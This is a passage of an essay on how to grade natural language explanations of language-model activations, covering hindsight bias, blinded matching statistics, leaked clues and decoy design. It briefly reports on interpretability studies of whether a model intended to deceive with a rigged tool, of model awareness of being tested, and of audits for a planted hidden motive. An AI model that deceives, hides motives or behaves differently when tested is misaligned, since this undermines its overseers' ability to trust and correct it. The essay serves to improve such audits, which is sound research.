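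A later experiment, reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, had more encouraging results. People who first judged an outcome with hindsight gave it 58.85% on average. When the researchers then asked them to judge it from foresight, the average fell to 49.22%, a drop about as large as the usual bias. Doing both tasks may have made the difference between them obvious, whereas Fischhoff's students answered only once. The lower average also doesn't show that each person recovered the judgement they would have made without knowing the outcome. It would still be unwise to rely on graders to disregard an answer they know.

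Fischhoff raises an objection to his own conclusion, which is that people may learn something from an outcome. A grader who sees a model correct its answer does have a reason to think that it was uncertain beforehand. The mistake is to give the explanation credit for this. If $C$ is the claim, $T$ the transcript and $E$ the explanation, Bayes' rule separates the two contributions:

$$\frac{P(C \mid T,E)}{P(\text{not } C \mid T,E)} = \frac{P(C \mid T)}{P(\text{not } C \mid T)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C,T)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C,T)}$$

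The first factor on the right is the odds that the claim is true given the transcript alone. The second is how much the explanation changes those odds, and it is above one only if the verbalizer is more likely to produce this explanation when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose the transcript makes the claim nine times as likely to be true as false, and the verbalizer would have written the same explanation either way. The grader should then be 90% confident in the claim but should learn nothing about the verbalizer. A grader who is asked only whether the explanation is accurate will report that 90% confidence, even though it comes entirely from the transcript.

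### A test can work better than its users' reasons for trusting it

The history of the Rorschach test gives us reason to be wary of expert readings, but also of dismissing a tool because people have misread it. In 1959, Little and Shneidman had specialists interpret the same people's records from the Rorschach and other tests without meeting the people tested. The specialists often disagreed with one another and tended to find disorders in people who had none.

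Yet the Rorschach does measure something. When critics reanalysed the data behind one widely cited defence of the test, they found that its scores explained 8% to 13% of the variance in the characteristics they were compared with, against 23% to 30% for the MMPI. A 2013 meta-analysis by Mihura and colleagues examined the Rorschach scores individually and found support for some of them, especially those concerned with disturbed thinking and perception. In a 2015 reply, Wood and colleagues, longtime critics of the test, accepted much of the evidence for those scores but disputed it for several scores meant to reflect emotion.

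Clinicians who believed that the Rorschach worked were therefore partly right, but many of the signs that convinced them were like the ones in the Chapmans' experiments, which people see whether or not they are there. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had a similar experience in the Israeli army, where he and his colleagues watched candidates for officer training work on a group task and formed clear impressions of who would lead well. Reports from the training school later showed that their forecasts were only slightly better than guesses. He recalled that learning this barely reduced their confidence when they judged the next group.

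Something similar could be true of a verbalizer. Experiments by Lek and colleagues on closely related sentences show that NLA explanations carry information about their source. But a researcher may trust the tool mostly because of a few striking sentences, read next to transcripts whose endings the researcher knew.

### Researchers reading transcripts they know

Much of the published evidence that makes NLAs seem impressive comes from case studies, in which researchers pick a transcript, read the explanations and publish selected excerpts. They usually know what the model did and sometimes have a theory about why.

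One case study uses a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Earlier research had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans to rhyme this with "rabbit" before it starts the second line, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the same plan in Opus 4.6. The explanation at the end of the first line mentions a rabbit repeatedly. It also mentions someone painting in a white jacket in summer, an unrelated detail that a reader looking for a rhyme will skip. "Rabbit" comes up so often that someone with no expectations would probably have noticed it too, so knowing the answer can't have added much here.

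Knowing the answer matters more in the case of the rigged tool, where Opus 4.6 reported the correct sum instead of the tool's wrong one. Some of the explanations mention deception and an awareness that something is incorrect, but only at the token where the model gives its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive anyone. This is reasonable, since a plan ought to appear earlier. But they also knew that the model's answer was correct, which makes an innocent reading seem natural. If the model had replaced a correct result with a wrong one, the same words at the same token would have looked like evidence of an intent to deceive. The attribution graph they used as a check traced where the number came from, which doesn't settle whether the model meant to mislead.

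In another case, Opus 4.6 kept giving a wrong answer, such as 48, after its working had repeatedly arrived at 24. Before they used the NLA, the researchers already suspected that the model had memorised problems with incorrect answers. Having a hypothesis is fine, but it guides which of several hundred words a reader takes seriously.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They recommend the tool mainly for generating hypotheses, and they checked their case studies by other means, such as searching the training data. If a hypothesis passes such a check, it doesn't matter much that the person who thought of it was biased. The bias becomes a problem when a reader treats the fit between explanation and transcript as the check.

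### Language models as graders

Language models do most of the large-scale grading of explanations. They can apply the same instructions to thousands of cases and have no reputation at stake. But researchers often give them the same knowledge that misleads people. The judge that checked NLA claims about Korean history had the source text, and the judge that scored audit reports had a rubric stating what the auditor was supposed to find.

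A judge that sees the source text can still reject false claims about what it contains, even when told to be lenient. In a 2026 experiment with NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the text and the explanation, and told it to split the explanation into claims, score each from 0 to 1, and be lenient in giving partial credit. The claims of an ordinary NLA still scored only 7.6% at the end of training. Those of a second NLA, whose training had started from deliberately false descriptions, scored 0.7%.

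The same instructions told the judge to skip any claim whose truth it couldn't determine. That is sensible, but it excludes most claims about what the model was thinking. If a judge has to rule on those claims, the transcript contains nothing to contradict them and often something that seems to support them, so knowing the transcript is most likely to inflate scores there.

Reference answers cause a different problem, because a judge can read their details into a vague answer. Suppose the reference answer is that the model doubts whether it carried a digit correctly, and an activation oracle answers that the model "is uncertain about its calculations". A judge comparing the two will find them compatible, and if told to give partial credit, it may well mark the oracle's answer correct. A judge that saw only the oracle's answer could not have identified the carried digit as the source of doubt,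 because that detail appears only in the reference answer.

A judge can also be too generous when comparing explanations with the results of other interpretability tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between NLA explanations and the features of a sparse autoencoder, but they caution that this is hard to measure precisely because NLA claims are often more specific than the features. If an explanation says that a user wants a vegan birthday cake and the matching feature is about food, the feature supports only part of the claim, and the judge has to decide how much credit to give.

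Fischhoff's design suggests a direct way to measure how a reference answer affects a judge's score. Researchers could have a judge grade the same explanation with the correct reference answer, with a plausible false one, and with none. If the explanation scores well with either reference answer, the score reflects the judge's willingness to find a fit.

### Why agreement between graders isn't accuracy

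The usual way to check a model grader is to compare its verdicts with a person's. This is worth doing because a grader that can't apply its instructions is useless. But two graders can agree because they share a mistake, as happens in graphology. King and Koehler cite a review by Dean in which graphologists' interpretations of handwriting correlated at 0.42 with one another. The correlation was 0.30 among people with no training, presumably because they too associate large writing with egotism. Graphologists' inferences correlated with people's personality at no more than about 0.12, so much of the agreement came from shared assumptions about what handwriting means.

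The best-documented check on an NLA grader involves the grader for test awareness. Two researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the model grader on 97% of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the grader was difficult to design because it had to distinguish explanations that refer to a benchmark or test from those that only describe a task's format or subject. An explanation that mentions "MMLU-style question conventions" counts as aware because MMLU is a well-known benchmark, but one that describes a "pedagogical Nigerian exam answer in progress" doesn't.

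This rule is workable, and the model grader applies it much as the two researchers do. But a model could recognise the style of a benchmark question without believing that anyone is testing it, just as a student can recognise an old exam question in a textbook. The model grader and the researchers would still agree in marking the explanation as aware.

Raw agreement also depends on how common positive cases are. If only 2% of explanations mention testing, two graders who each flag 2% of them at random will agree 96% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

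$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the graders agree on 97% of explanations, kappa is 0.94 when each flags half of them, 0.83 when each flags 10%, and only 0.23 when each flags 2%. Percentage agreement is therefore hard to interpret without the share of explanations flagged.

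Small errors can also add up, since one flagged explanation out of 50 is enough to mark a whole transcript as aware. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of explanations independently, it would mark about 40% of transcripts by mistake. Evidence suggests that its errors are much rarer. Of 50 ordinary coding transcripts from inside Anthropic, the grader marked only two, so it read about 2,400 explanations of the other 48 without flagging any.

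The two conversations the grader did mark were about designing evaluations. It had probably read the explanations correctly, since they would naturally mention evaluations. But the conversations weren't themselves evaluations, and a person applying the same rule to the same explanations would have marked them too. The researchers learned what the conversations were about by looking at the transcripts, which comparing graders doesn't require.

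They don't mention blinding in their description of the hand-grading. If the two researchers had seen the model's verdicts before giving their own, or knew which explanations came from tests and which from ordinary use, that could have raised the agreement. The effect may have been small with a rule this explicit, but it would have been easy to hide both.

The other check, which involved more judgement, was of reports by AI agents that had used different sets of tools to investigate a model with a planted hidden motive. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports against a rubric adapted from earlier research. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought the original rubric gave too little credit to reports that had found the motive by looking inside the model rather than in its training data, so they added a clause to credit such evidence. Two of them then graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric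 until Claude's verdicts matched theirs, before freezing it and using it for every report.

Freezing the rubric was good practice, since it stopped the researchers from adjusting it further as results came in. The new clause is also defensible, because an auditor who finds the right answer inside the model has still found it. But the clause helps reports that rely on internal evidence, and NLAs were one of the tools under test. Agreement on those 22 reports also doesn't measure the grader's accuracy, because the researchers changed the rubric until the grader agreed with them. They would need quite a few new reports to measure it, since even if the grader matched them on 22 out of 22, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be as high as 13%. Again, they don't mention blinding, and a report that quotes NLA explanations reveals which tool the agent had.

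The experiment does protect against hindsight in one way. The agents that read the NLA explanations ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the earlier paper describing the planted motive. Each agent had to commit to a written conclusion before a grader who knew the answer saw it. The grader could still be too generous, but the agent couldn't use prior knowledge of the answer to pick out the right phrase from an explanation.

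## Blinded matching of explanations to cases

In blinded matching, the grader gets several explanations and several cases and has to work out which belong together. Because the grader doesn't know the answer, they can't read it into an explanation.

Someone other than the grader picks $k$ cases, such as transcripts, and runs the verbalizer once on each. This person removes file names, token positions and anything else that could link an explanation to its case. They then shuffle the explanations and the cases separately, give each a random label, and keep a key listing the true pairs. The grader matches each explanation to a different case and submits all the matches before anyone opens the key.

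Suppose the six cases are transcripts of a model doing long multiplication, and one of the explanations is "the model is uncertain about its calculation". This explanation fits most of the transcripts about equally well, so the grader can only guess which one it belongs to. Being generous doesn't help, because the grader can match the explanation to only one transcript.

### How many pairs a grader gets right by luck

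Each explanation has a $1/k$ chance of landing on its own case, and there are $k$ explanations. Random matching therefore gives one correct pair on average, whether there are four pairs or four hundred. The number of ways to get exactly $m$ pairs right is

$$N(m) = \binom{k}{m} D_{k-m}$$

The first factor counts the ways to choose which $m$ explanations are right. The second, $D_{k-m}$, counts the ways to arrange the others so that all of them are wrong. For zero to six items, $D$ is 1, 0, 1, 2, 9, 44 and 265. Six explanations can go with six cases in 720 ways:

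| Correct pairs | Number of ways | Probability of at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 265 | 1 |
| 1 | 264 | 0.632 |
| 2 | 135 | 0.265 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.078 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.001 |

Exactly five correct pairs is impossible, because the last explanation would have only its own case left. The probability of getting four or more pairs right by chance is 16/720, or about 0.022, so a score that high is fair evidence that the explanations carry some information about their cases. The probability of getting three or more right by chance is 56/720, or about 0.078, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

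Very small sets are of little use, since a grader who guesses will match three pairs perfectly one time in six. In larger sets, the probability of guessing four or more pairs correctly is about 0.02, regardless of the number of pairs. A grader can't keep thirty transcripts in mind at once, so it is more practical to run several separate sets of six. Across 20 such sets, a grader who guesses will get 20 pairs right on average, and 30 or more only about 2% of the time.

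### Why choices from one set aren't independent

A researcher can instead give each explanation its own list of options, containing the true case and several others that appear nowhere else in the test. The choices are then independent, so the binomial formula applies. With six explanations and six options for each, the probability of guessing four or more correctly is about 0.009. This is less than half the probability when the explanations are matched to one shared set of six cases, so anyone who applies the binomial formula to a shared set will overstate the evidence.

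The US National Academies' *Paranormal Phenomena*, a chapter reviewing research on supposed psychic powers, gives an example with two descriptions and two places. A judge who assigns the first description to place A will almost certainly assign the second to place B, so both are right or both are wrong. A judge who guesses therefore has a 50% chance of getting both right, not the 25% that two independent guesses would give. In 1976, two researchers reported that five of their first six experiments on psychic viewing were statistically significant. When a critic, Kennedy, corrected in 1979 for their treating such matches as independent, only two were.

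Graders can also rank all the cases for each explanation, or rate every pair from 0 to 100. This gives some credit for near misses, such as placing the right case second out of six. Ratings from a shared set aren't independent either, but a permutation test accounts for this. The researcher adds up the ratings of the six true pairs, computes the same total for each of the 720 ways to match explanations to cases, and counts how many totals are at least as high as the true one.

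### Matching people to descriptions

Psychologists faced the same scoring problem in the 1930s. A personality sketch is as hard to score as a paragraph from an NLA, but correct pairings are easy to count. D. W. Chapman published the statistics of the matching method in 1934, and Philip Vernon surveyed its use in personality research in the *Psychological Bulletin* in 1936. *The evaluation of the matching method* (1936) compared the available ways of testing whether a number of correct matches was significant. However, matching tests a description as a whole, so a good score doesn't show which of its claims helped the judge.

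The best-known test of this kind is Carlson's *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (1983), which *Nature* published in 1985. For each of 116 people, an astrologer received a natal chart, showing the positions of the planets at the person's birth, and three profiles from the California Personality Inventory, a 480-item true-or-false questionnaire. One profile belonged to the person and the other two came from people chosen at random. Guessing would pick the right profile a third of the time, and the astrologers who advised on the design predicted that astrologers would pick it at least half the time.

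Carlson blinded the experiment carefully. Every person had a five-digit code, and a professor kept the list of names so that neither the astrologers nor Carlson could see it. The charts left out the place and time of birth so that astrologers couldn't draw on regional stereotypes. In a second part of the experiment, volunteers tried to pick out their own astrological reading and their own questionnaire profile. Carlson gave the profiles different codes from the readings so that volunteers wouldn't notice a number that appeared twice.

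The astrologers chose the right profile 40 times out of 116, or 34%. That is close to chance and 3.3 standard deviations below their prediction. Carlson had decided beforehand that a shortfall of 2.5 standard deviations would be enough to reject the prediction. The astrologers were no more likely to be right when they rated the fit highly.

The volunteers also picked their own reading 34% of the time, but Carlson drew no conclusion from this. They had done little better with the questionnaire, choosing their own profile 45% of the time. A control group, who saw sets of profiles that didn't include their own, picked the supposedly correct one 42% of the time. If people can't recognise an accurate description of themselves, their failure to recognise a horoscope can't be used to judge astrology.

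A matching test of a verbalizer needs a similar check. Someone who has read the transcripts can write accurate descriptions of them, and graders can try to match each description to its transcript. If the graders fail, a chance score for the verbalizer's explanations is uninformative.

Ertel (2009), in *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests*, reanalysed the results and thought Carlson's verdict was too harsh. The correct profile was the astrologers' first or second choice in 86 cases, compared with about 77 expected by chance (p = 0.054). Carlson had planned to test this combination but reported only that the rate of third choices was consistent with chance. Ertel also found a weak correlation between the astrologers' ratings and the correct answers (p = 0.037). The design also drew objections. One astrologer withdrew after noticing that the three profiles were often very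 similar, and the psychologist Hans Eysenck complained that nobody should interpret the questionnaire without knowing a person's sex, which Carlson had deliberately withheld.

Some of this criticism is fair, since with 116 cases Carlson could rule out a success rate of one half but not a small advantage over guessing. But Ertel treats the ratings as a replication of the choices, even though the same astrologers made both while looking at the same profiles. Also, by Ertel's own count, only 5 of the 19 profiles that astrologers rated most highly, at 9 or 10, were correct, which is fewer than guessing would give on average.

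In *Star Wars*, Dean and Kelly stand by their 2003 review, which found no support for astrology in tests of astrologers. *Dr Geoffrey Dean & Research Sceptical of Astrology*, published on an astrologers' website, objects that sceptics credit Carlson's experiment with an effect size of 0.017 when Ertel calculated 0.15. Ertel got that figure by combining first and second choices. Researchers who test a verbalizer can avoid this sort of dispute by deciding in advance whether to count first choices, ranks or ratings.

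### Clues left in transcripts

Blinding can fail even when nobody tells the judge the answer. In the 1970s, the physicists Harold Puthoff and Russell Targ reported that people could describe distant places by psychic means, which they called remote viewing. One person drove to a randomly chosen place while the subject stayed in the laboratory and described it into a tape recorder. A judge later visited each place and ranked the transcripts by how well they fitted it. In the first series, which had nine sessions with a subject called Pat Price, the judge ranked the right transcript first for seven of the nine places. Random one-to-one matching would do that well about once in 10,000 attempts.

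Marks and Kammann (1978) reported in *Information transmission in remote viewing experiments* that they had repeated the experiments without success. They also suspected that the original judge had used clues in the transcripts, such as the remark "second place of the day". When they removed such remarks from five of the Price transcripts, two new judges did no better than chance.

The clues were useful because the judge's list gave the places in the order they were visited, which Puthoff later acknowledged was an error. Anyone who could put the transcripts in order could match them to the places without reading the descriptions. Marks (1982), in *Remote Viewing Revisited*, tried this with judges in New Zealand, 12,000 kilometres away. Using only the stray remarks and the list, they matched the transcripts as accurately as the original judge.

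Marks found 24 clues, including dates and times, in six transcripts from a second series with a subject called Hella Hammid. In one transcript, Hammid complained that the traveller had said "I'll see you in church" on leaving, and one of the places was a church. In another, she mentioned a pumpkin field she had noticed on the way back, so the pumpkin patch had to belong to an earlier session. Three remote judges ranked the transcripts using these clues, the lists of places and a map, without seeing the descriptions. Their ranks for the correct transcripts added up to 8, 8 and 10, where 6 would be perfect. The original judge's total was 9.

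Puthoff and Targ (1979) replied with a new test in *Information Transmission in Remote Viewing Experiments*. The psychologist Charles Tart removed every phrase that could indicate order from the nine Price transcripts, shuffled both lists, and gave them to a new judge, who again matched seven of nine. Tart had picked her because she matched all five transcripts in a practice set, while another candidate matched only one. He suggested that Marks and Kammann's judges had lacked the skill or motivation for the task.

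But editing can't remove every clue. According to the National Academies chapter, the experimenters took the subject to each place right after the session. Someone who has just visited a tower is unlikely to describe a tower next time, so later descriptions tend to fit the earlier places badly. A judge can then beat chance even if no sentence refers to an earlier session.

This problem doesn't arise when a verbalizer explains each activation separately, because it has no access to its previous answers. It could arise if an AI agent investigated several transcripts in one session and wrote a report on each, since the agent might avoid repeating itself.

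In a small set, a single clue can greatly inflate a grader's score. If one of six pairs is obvious and the grader guesses the other five, they will get one of those five right on average. The probability of matching four or more pairs correctly rises from 0.022 with pure guessing to 0.092 with one obvious pair and 0.29 with two.

### Clues in a verbalizer's output

Explanations of activations contain plenty of clues like these:

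| Clue | How it gives the pair away | How to mask it | What masking may remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted final words | The grader looks for the transcript with the same phrase | Delete quotations | A word the model was planning to use |
| Formatting | Only one transcript contains a numbered list, code or Korean text | Delete mentions of layout and language | Signs that the model is about to change language |
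| Topic words | Only one transcript is about ice cubes | Replace names and subject terms with general ones, or use cases on the same topic | A secret word or the object of a plan |
| Labels and order | File names or positions follow the order of the cases | Relabel and shuffle both lists | Nothing |

Quoted words are a particular problem with NLAs, whose explanations often refer to the end of the text. The explanation of the passage about Jonn Hart guessed his name wrong, but it presented the guesses as a quotation from the "final clause" and included the words "his actual full name is". A grader could match it to the right passage from those words alone.

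Whether this counts as cheating depends on what the researcher wants to know. The phrase is a legitimate clue when the test is meant to check whether the explanation conveys what the text was about. It is a problem when the researcher wants to know whether the explanation reveals something the model was thinking, because the grader could match all six pairs from quoted phrases without using any claim about the model's thoughts. A verbalizer can pass such a test just by recovering the input text.

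The same caution applies to a blinded test by Lek and colleagues. A language model acting as judge was given an explanation without the source text and had to pick the text's true next 32 tokens from ten candidates. With explanations from the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the judge was right between 96.6% and 99.0% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. But a judge can often recognise the continuation from just the topic and the last few words of a passage, so the result doesn't show that an explanation's claims about the model's predictions are correct.

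Masking can remove findings along with clues, because the same word can be both. In the couplet about the carrot, "rabbit" would help a grader pick out the right poem, but it is also the rhyme that Opus 4.6 was planning. Deleting mentions of Russian from the explanations of the language-switching transcripts would remove what led the researchers to the faulty training data. Masking names, numbers and quotations would discard details that mattered more for reconstruction than topics did in the July 2026 experiment with Qwen3.6-27B.

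A sensible procedure is to write the masking rules before anyone sees a score and apply them to every explanation. The person or language model doing the masking shouldn't know the correct matches, or they might leave in details that help the graders. One group of graders can then match the original explanations and another group the masked ones. If the masked explanations still score well above chance, the score didn't depend on the masked clues. If their score falls to chance, either the graders had relied on those clues or the masking removed real content, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

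Sometimes it is better to change the cases than the explanations. To test the claim that a model doubts its answer, a researcher can show graders only what the model did after the activation, such as whether it went back and corrected itself. An explanation's quotations from earlier in the transcript will then be much less useful for matching it to a case. This works only for states that affect what the model does next, and the continuation may still reveal the topic. The researcher must also choose how similar the cases are to one another, which largely determines how hard the test is.

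### Finding the odd one out

Machine learning researchers already use blinded tests of a simpler kind. In 2009, Chang and colleagues introduced word intrusion to evaluate topic models, which are programs that find groups of related words in a collection of documents. People saw words from one group with an outsider mixed in, and had to pick it out. If "mortgage" were mixed in with "violin", "cello", "flute" and "trumpet", most people would spot it at once. If the program had grouped words with nothing in common, people would have to guess.

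Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted this to the features of sparse autoencoders. The grader sees five short texts, four of which activate a feature, and has to find the one that doesn't. The researchers acted as the human graders and averaged 65% accuracy over 56 features from a small language model, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven.

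The four genuine examples have the activating words highlighted, so an intruder without highlighting would be easy to spot. Paulo and Belrose therefore highlighted random words in the intruder, about as many as in the genuine examples. They also shuffled the features, because a person who sees the same feature several times in a row can learn what it responds to. A language model doesn't have this problem if it starts each question in a fresh context.

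Language models were reasonable substitutes for people here. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the human scores, though the features were generally harder for it to interpret. A method that needs less compute, using a small model to measure how similar the texts are without anyone having to choose between them, had a correlation of only 0.48.

A grader can also do worse than chance. In one variation, all five texts activated the feature, but the intruder activated it strongly and the others weakly. Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder only about 13% of the time, while guessing would find it 20% of the time. A score that far below chance means that the grader is picking up on a real difference but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. A researcher who tests only for scores above chance would miss this.

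Paulo and Belrose's test involves no explanations, so it measures whether a feature is interpretable rather than whether anyone has described it correctly. But it would be easy to adapt to a verbalizer. A researcher could take four explanations from transcripts in which the model was using a rigged tool and one from a transcript in which the tool worked properly, then ask a grader to find the odd one out. The grader wouldn't see the transcripts, so they couldn't read details from them into the explanations. If each question used new transcripts, the choices would be independent and the binomial formula would apply. The transcripts would need to cover similar topics, or the grader might choose an explanation because its topic was different.

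## Choosing the wrong alternatives a grader must reject

In 1955, the psychologist Norman Sundberg asked people to choose between two interpretations of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire they had filled in. One interpretation came from their own answers and the other was a fake, written in general terms. Dickson and Kelly report that the women tended to prefer the fake, while the men didn't.

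The real interpretations may still have contained something specific. A fake that fits almost everyone also fits the person choosing, so many people were probably comparing two descriptions that were both largely true. They had to choose on some other basis, such as which was more flattering.

People are better at picking out their own personality profile when the alternative describes them inaccurately. In 1979, Greene and colleagues gave students their own profile from a personality questionnaire along with its inverse, in which every high score became a low one. Final-year and graduate students reliably picked their own. Second-year students failed in the first experiment, which included only 17 of them, but succeeded in a second. In *Science versus the stars* (2008), 52 students picked their real profile from another questionnaire over a bogus one more often than chance, but couldn't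 do the same with summaries of their astrological charts.

A matching test measures only the distinctions that its decoys (the wrong options) force a grader to make. A grader can reject an inverted profile by judging whether someone is outgoing or shy. Rejecting a generic profile is harder because the grader has to judge whether a description contains anything beyond what is true of most people, which untrained people may not think to check. In a 1976 experiment by Schroeder and Lesyk, first-year students found a Barnum sketch (a description that fits almost anyone) as informative as a genuine one, but clinical psychology students found the genuine one more informative.

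On a web page also called *Science versus the Stars*, astrologers object that people easily recognise a profile that repeats their answers to the questions. This objection is fair and applies equally to a verbalizer that only repeats the input text.

### Four kinds of decoy

Take the model that wrote 4,032 as the product of 47 and 86, then corrected it to 4,042. A researcher wants to know whether the explanation of an activation just after the first answer reveals the model's doubt. The researcher could use any of these decoys:

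| Decoy | Example | What a grader needs to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Random other case | A transcript about lentil soup | The topic |
| Case on the same topic | A transcript in which the model multiplies 63 by 28 | The particular problem, or what happened in it |
| Minimal pair | The same multiplication, but the model writes 4,042 at once and moves on | Whether the first answer was wrong or in doubt |
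| Generic explanation | "The model is doing a calculation and may check the result" | Anything specific to this case |

The first three decoys can be wrong cases, as here, or the verbalizer's explanations of those cases. A random case is the easiest decoy to make and tests the least. A grader can reject the soup case after reading only "The model is doing arithmetic", so explanations that never go beyond the topic can still get a perfect score against random cases.

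If a decoy is on the same topic, the grader can't reject it by topic but can still use other details. For example, if the explanation mentions the number 47, the grader can reject the transcript about 63 and 28 without knowing anything about doubt.

In a minimal pair, two cases differ in a single fact, so the grader has to use that fact to tell them apart. These pairs are the most informative and the hardest to make. A researcher can run the model many times on the same problem and look for one run with the mistake and one without it. But the two transcripts will contain different numbers, so a grader can match an explanation that quotes "4,032" to the right transcript even if the explanation doesn't describe any doubt.

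A generic explanation is a different kind of alternative because it isn't wrong. A grader told to pick the accurate description could choose it without making a mistake, so graders should instead be told to pick the explanation the verbalizer produced for this case. If they pick the generic one as often as the real one, the real explanation contains nothing specific that they can use.

### What each judge should see

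The most thorough evaluation of NLA explanations along these lines is by Lek and colleagues. They use one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as three separate judges and restrict what each one sees:

- The utility judge sees the explanation and a multiple-choice question, but not the source text.
- The source-support judge sees the explanation and the source text, and must quote the text whenever it marks a claim as supported or contradicted.
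- The writing judge sees only the explanation, and looks for unclear wording, contradictions and repetition.

Two of these judges rejected the explanation that gave three false names for the singer Jonn Hart. The source-support judge marked the names as contradicted by the text. The writing judge couldn't check whether the names were false, but it rejected the explanation because one man can't have three different real names. The source-support judge skips predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation, so the high rates of unsupported claims in these NLAs cover only statements about the text.

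Only the utility judge faces decoys, which are wrong answers to its questions. Twelve of its tasks are about the source text. Some test meaning, such as the topic, the sentiment, or whether one statement follows from another. Others test whether an exact name appears, or what tense, language or form of pronoun the text uses. Each task has 112 texts and 2 to 14 possible answers. The judge averaged between 79.4% and 85.7% across the twelve tasks with explanations from the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Identifying the topic requires much less detail than recognising an exact name, so the average doesn't show which kind of information the explanations carry.

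The judge scored even higher when it picked a text's true continuation from ten candidates. Difficulty depends more on how similar the options are than on how many there are, so choosing among ten can be easier than choosing between two.

Another task is closer to what an auditor would want to know. Lek and colleagues took an activation at the first token of a model's reply to a user, and the judge had to predict from an explanation of that activation whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. They averaged F1 scores across the three types of reply. For refusals, F1 combines the share of predicted refusals that were real with the share of real refusals the judge caught. Average scores for the released NLAs ranged from 65.1% for Llama-3.3-70B to 84.1% for Gemma-3-27B. The wrong answers here concern the model's behaviour, but the judge might still predict it well from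 the topic, since a request for something dangerous makes a refusal likely.

### Who lent the book?

To test whether explanations carry more than such broad cues, Lek and colleagues built hard negatives, which are explanations of closely related texts. In each of the twelve datasets, they looked for pairs of texts with similar wording and wrote, for each pair, a question whose answer differs between the two texts. This produced 658 pairs. They gave the judge one explanation, the question and both answers, and recorded the probability it assigned to the right answer. They then repeated each question with the answers swapped, in case the judge favoured one position.

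In their example about the book, suppose the source is "Alice lent Bob a book", so the right answer to "Who lent the book?" is Alice. If its explanation mentions that Alice is the lender, the judge might give Alice a probability of 0.9. The explanation of the reversed sentence mentions that Bob is the lender, so with that one the judge might give Alice only 0.1. The hard-negative separation is the logarithm of the ratio:

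$$\log\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.2$$

The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. If the verbalizer invented names and wrote that Carol lent David a book, the separation would be about zero. That explanation looks more specific than "someone lent a book" but is no more useful for answering the question. If the verbalizer reliably swapped the two people, the separation would be −2.2.

In the NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained, the separation roughly doubled early in training, to 1.2–2.4 nats. This is good evidence for NLAs. A verbalizer that learned to write safe generalities would have lost separation, because generalities apply to both texts in a pair. Training for reconstruction taught these verbalizers to include more of what distinguishes a text from a similar one, even while the share of unsupported claims grew.

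Lek and colleagues also split the separation in two by asking the judge the same questions without any explanation:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{matched}}}{p_{\text{hard}}} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{matched}}}{p_{\text{none}}}}_{\text{gain}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{hard}}}}_{\text{penalty}}$$

Later in training, the right explanation helped the judge by only 0.31–0.49 nats (the gain), while the wrong one hurt it by 0.91–1.86 nats (the penalty). The separation seems to come mostly from wrong explanations misleading the judge rather than from right ones informing it.

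But the wrong explanation for one text is the right explanation for its partner. In the example with Alice and Bob, the judge would give each answer a probability of 0.5 without an explanation, so the gain is log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, and the penalty is log(0.5/0.1), or 1.61. The penalty is nearly three times the gain, although both explanations are equally good. With two equally likely answers, the gain can't exceed log 2, about 0.69, while the penalty has no upper limit. Informative explanations should therefore produce a large penalty, and it shouldn't count against them.

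If the judge were equally confident about every pair, a gain of 0.49 would come with a penalty of about 1.0. The measured penalties go up to 1.86, so the judge was probably very sure about some pairs and guessing, or wrong, about others. A few confident answers can raise an average of logarithms a lot, so it would help to also report the percentage of pairs the judge got right.

Many of the pairs were probably less alike than the two sentences about the book. Each text could only be paired with one of the other 111 in its dataset, and Lek and colleagues paired 1,316 of the 1,344 texts, so they can't have been very selective. Some pairs may differ in subject as well as in the fact the question asks about. The questions are also about the source text, so a verbalizer could answer them all by recovering the text from the activation. A high separation is evidence against Barnum statements, but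 it doesn't confirm any claim about what the model was thinking.

### Inputs a label should not cover

Labels for neurons and features also need decoys, which in this case are inputs. The label "days of the week" implies that a neuron responds to "Monday" and "Thursday" and doesn't respond to "pizza". Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested both implications in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), using labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL.

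The researchers drew 300 neurons at random from about 1,700 whose labels had scored at least 0.8 in the original simulator test. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label covers and put each into a sentence. If the neuron did not activate on one of these phrases, the label was too broad. The researchers also searched a large body of text for phrases that did activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 decided whether the label covered them. If the label did not cover such a phrase, it was too narrow or wrong.

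On average, the neurons responded to 64% of the phrases their labels covered, and the labels covered 50% of the phrases the neurons responded to. The average F1 score, which combines these two percentages, was 0.56. One neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday". Another, labeled as responding to four-digit years, responded to 1959 but not to 2003.

This result is disappointing because these were supposed to be the best labels available. Still, the labels carried some information about their neurons, since the F1 score was 0.00 when Huang and colleagues paired labels with random neurons.

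Random pairings matter more when a test makes it easier for a label to score well. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict, from several neurons at once, whether a phrase falls under a label. The F1 score rose to 0.73 with 16 neurons whose labels were similar to the one being tested, but this was only 0.04 higher than with 16 random neurons.

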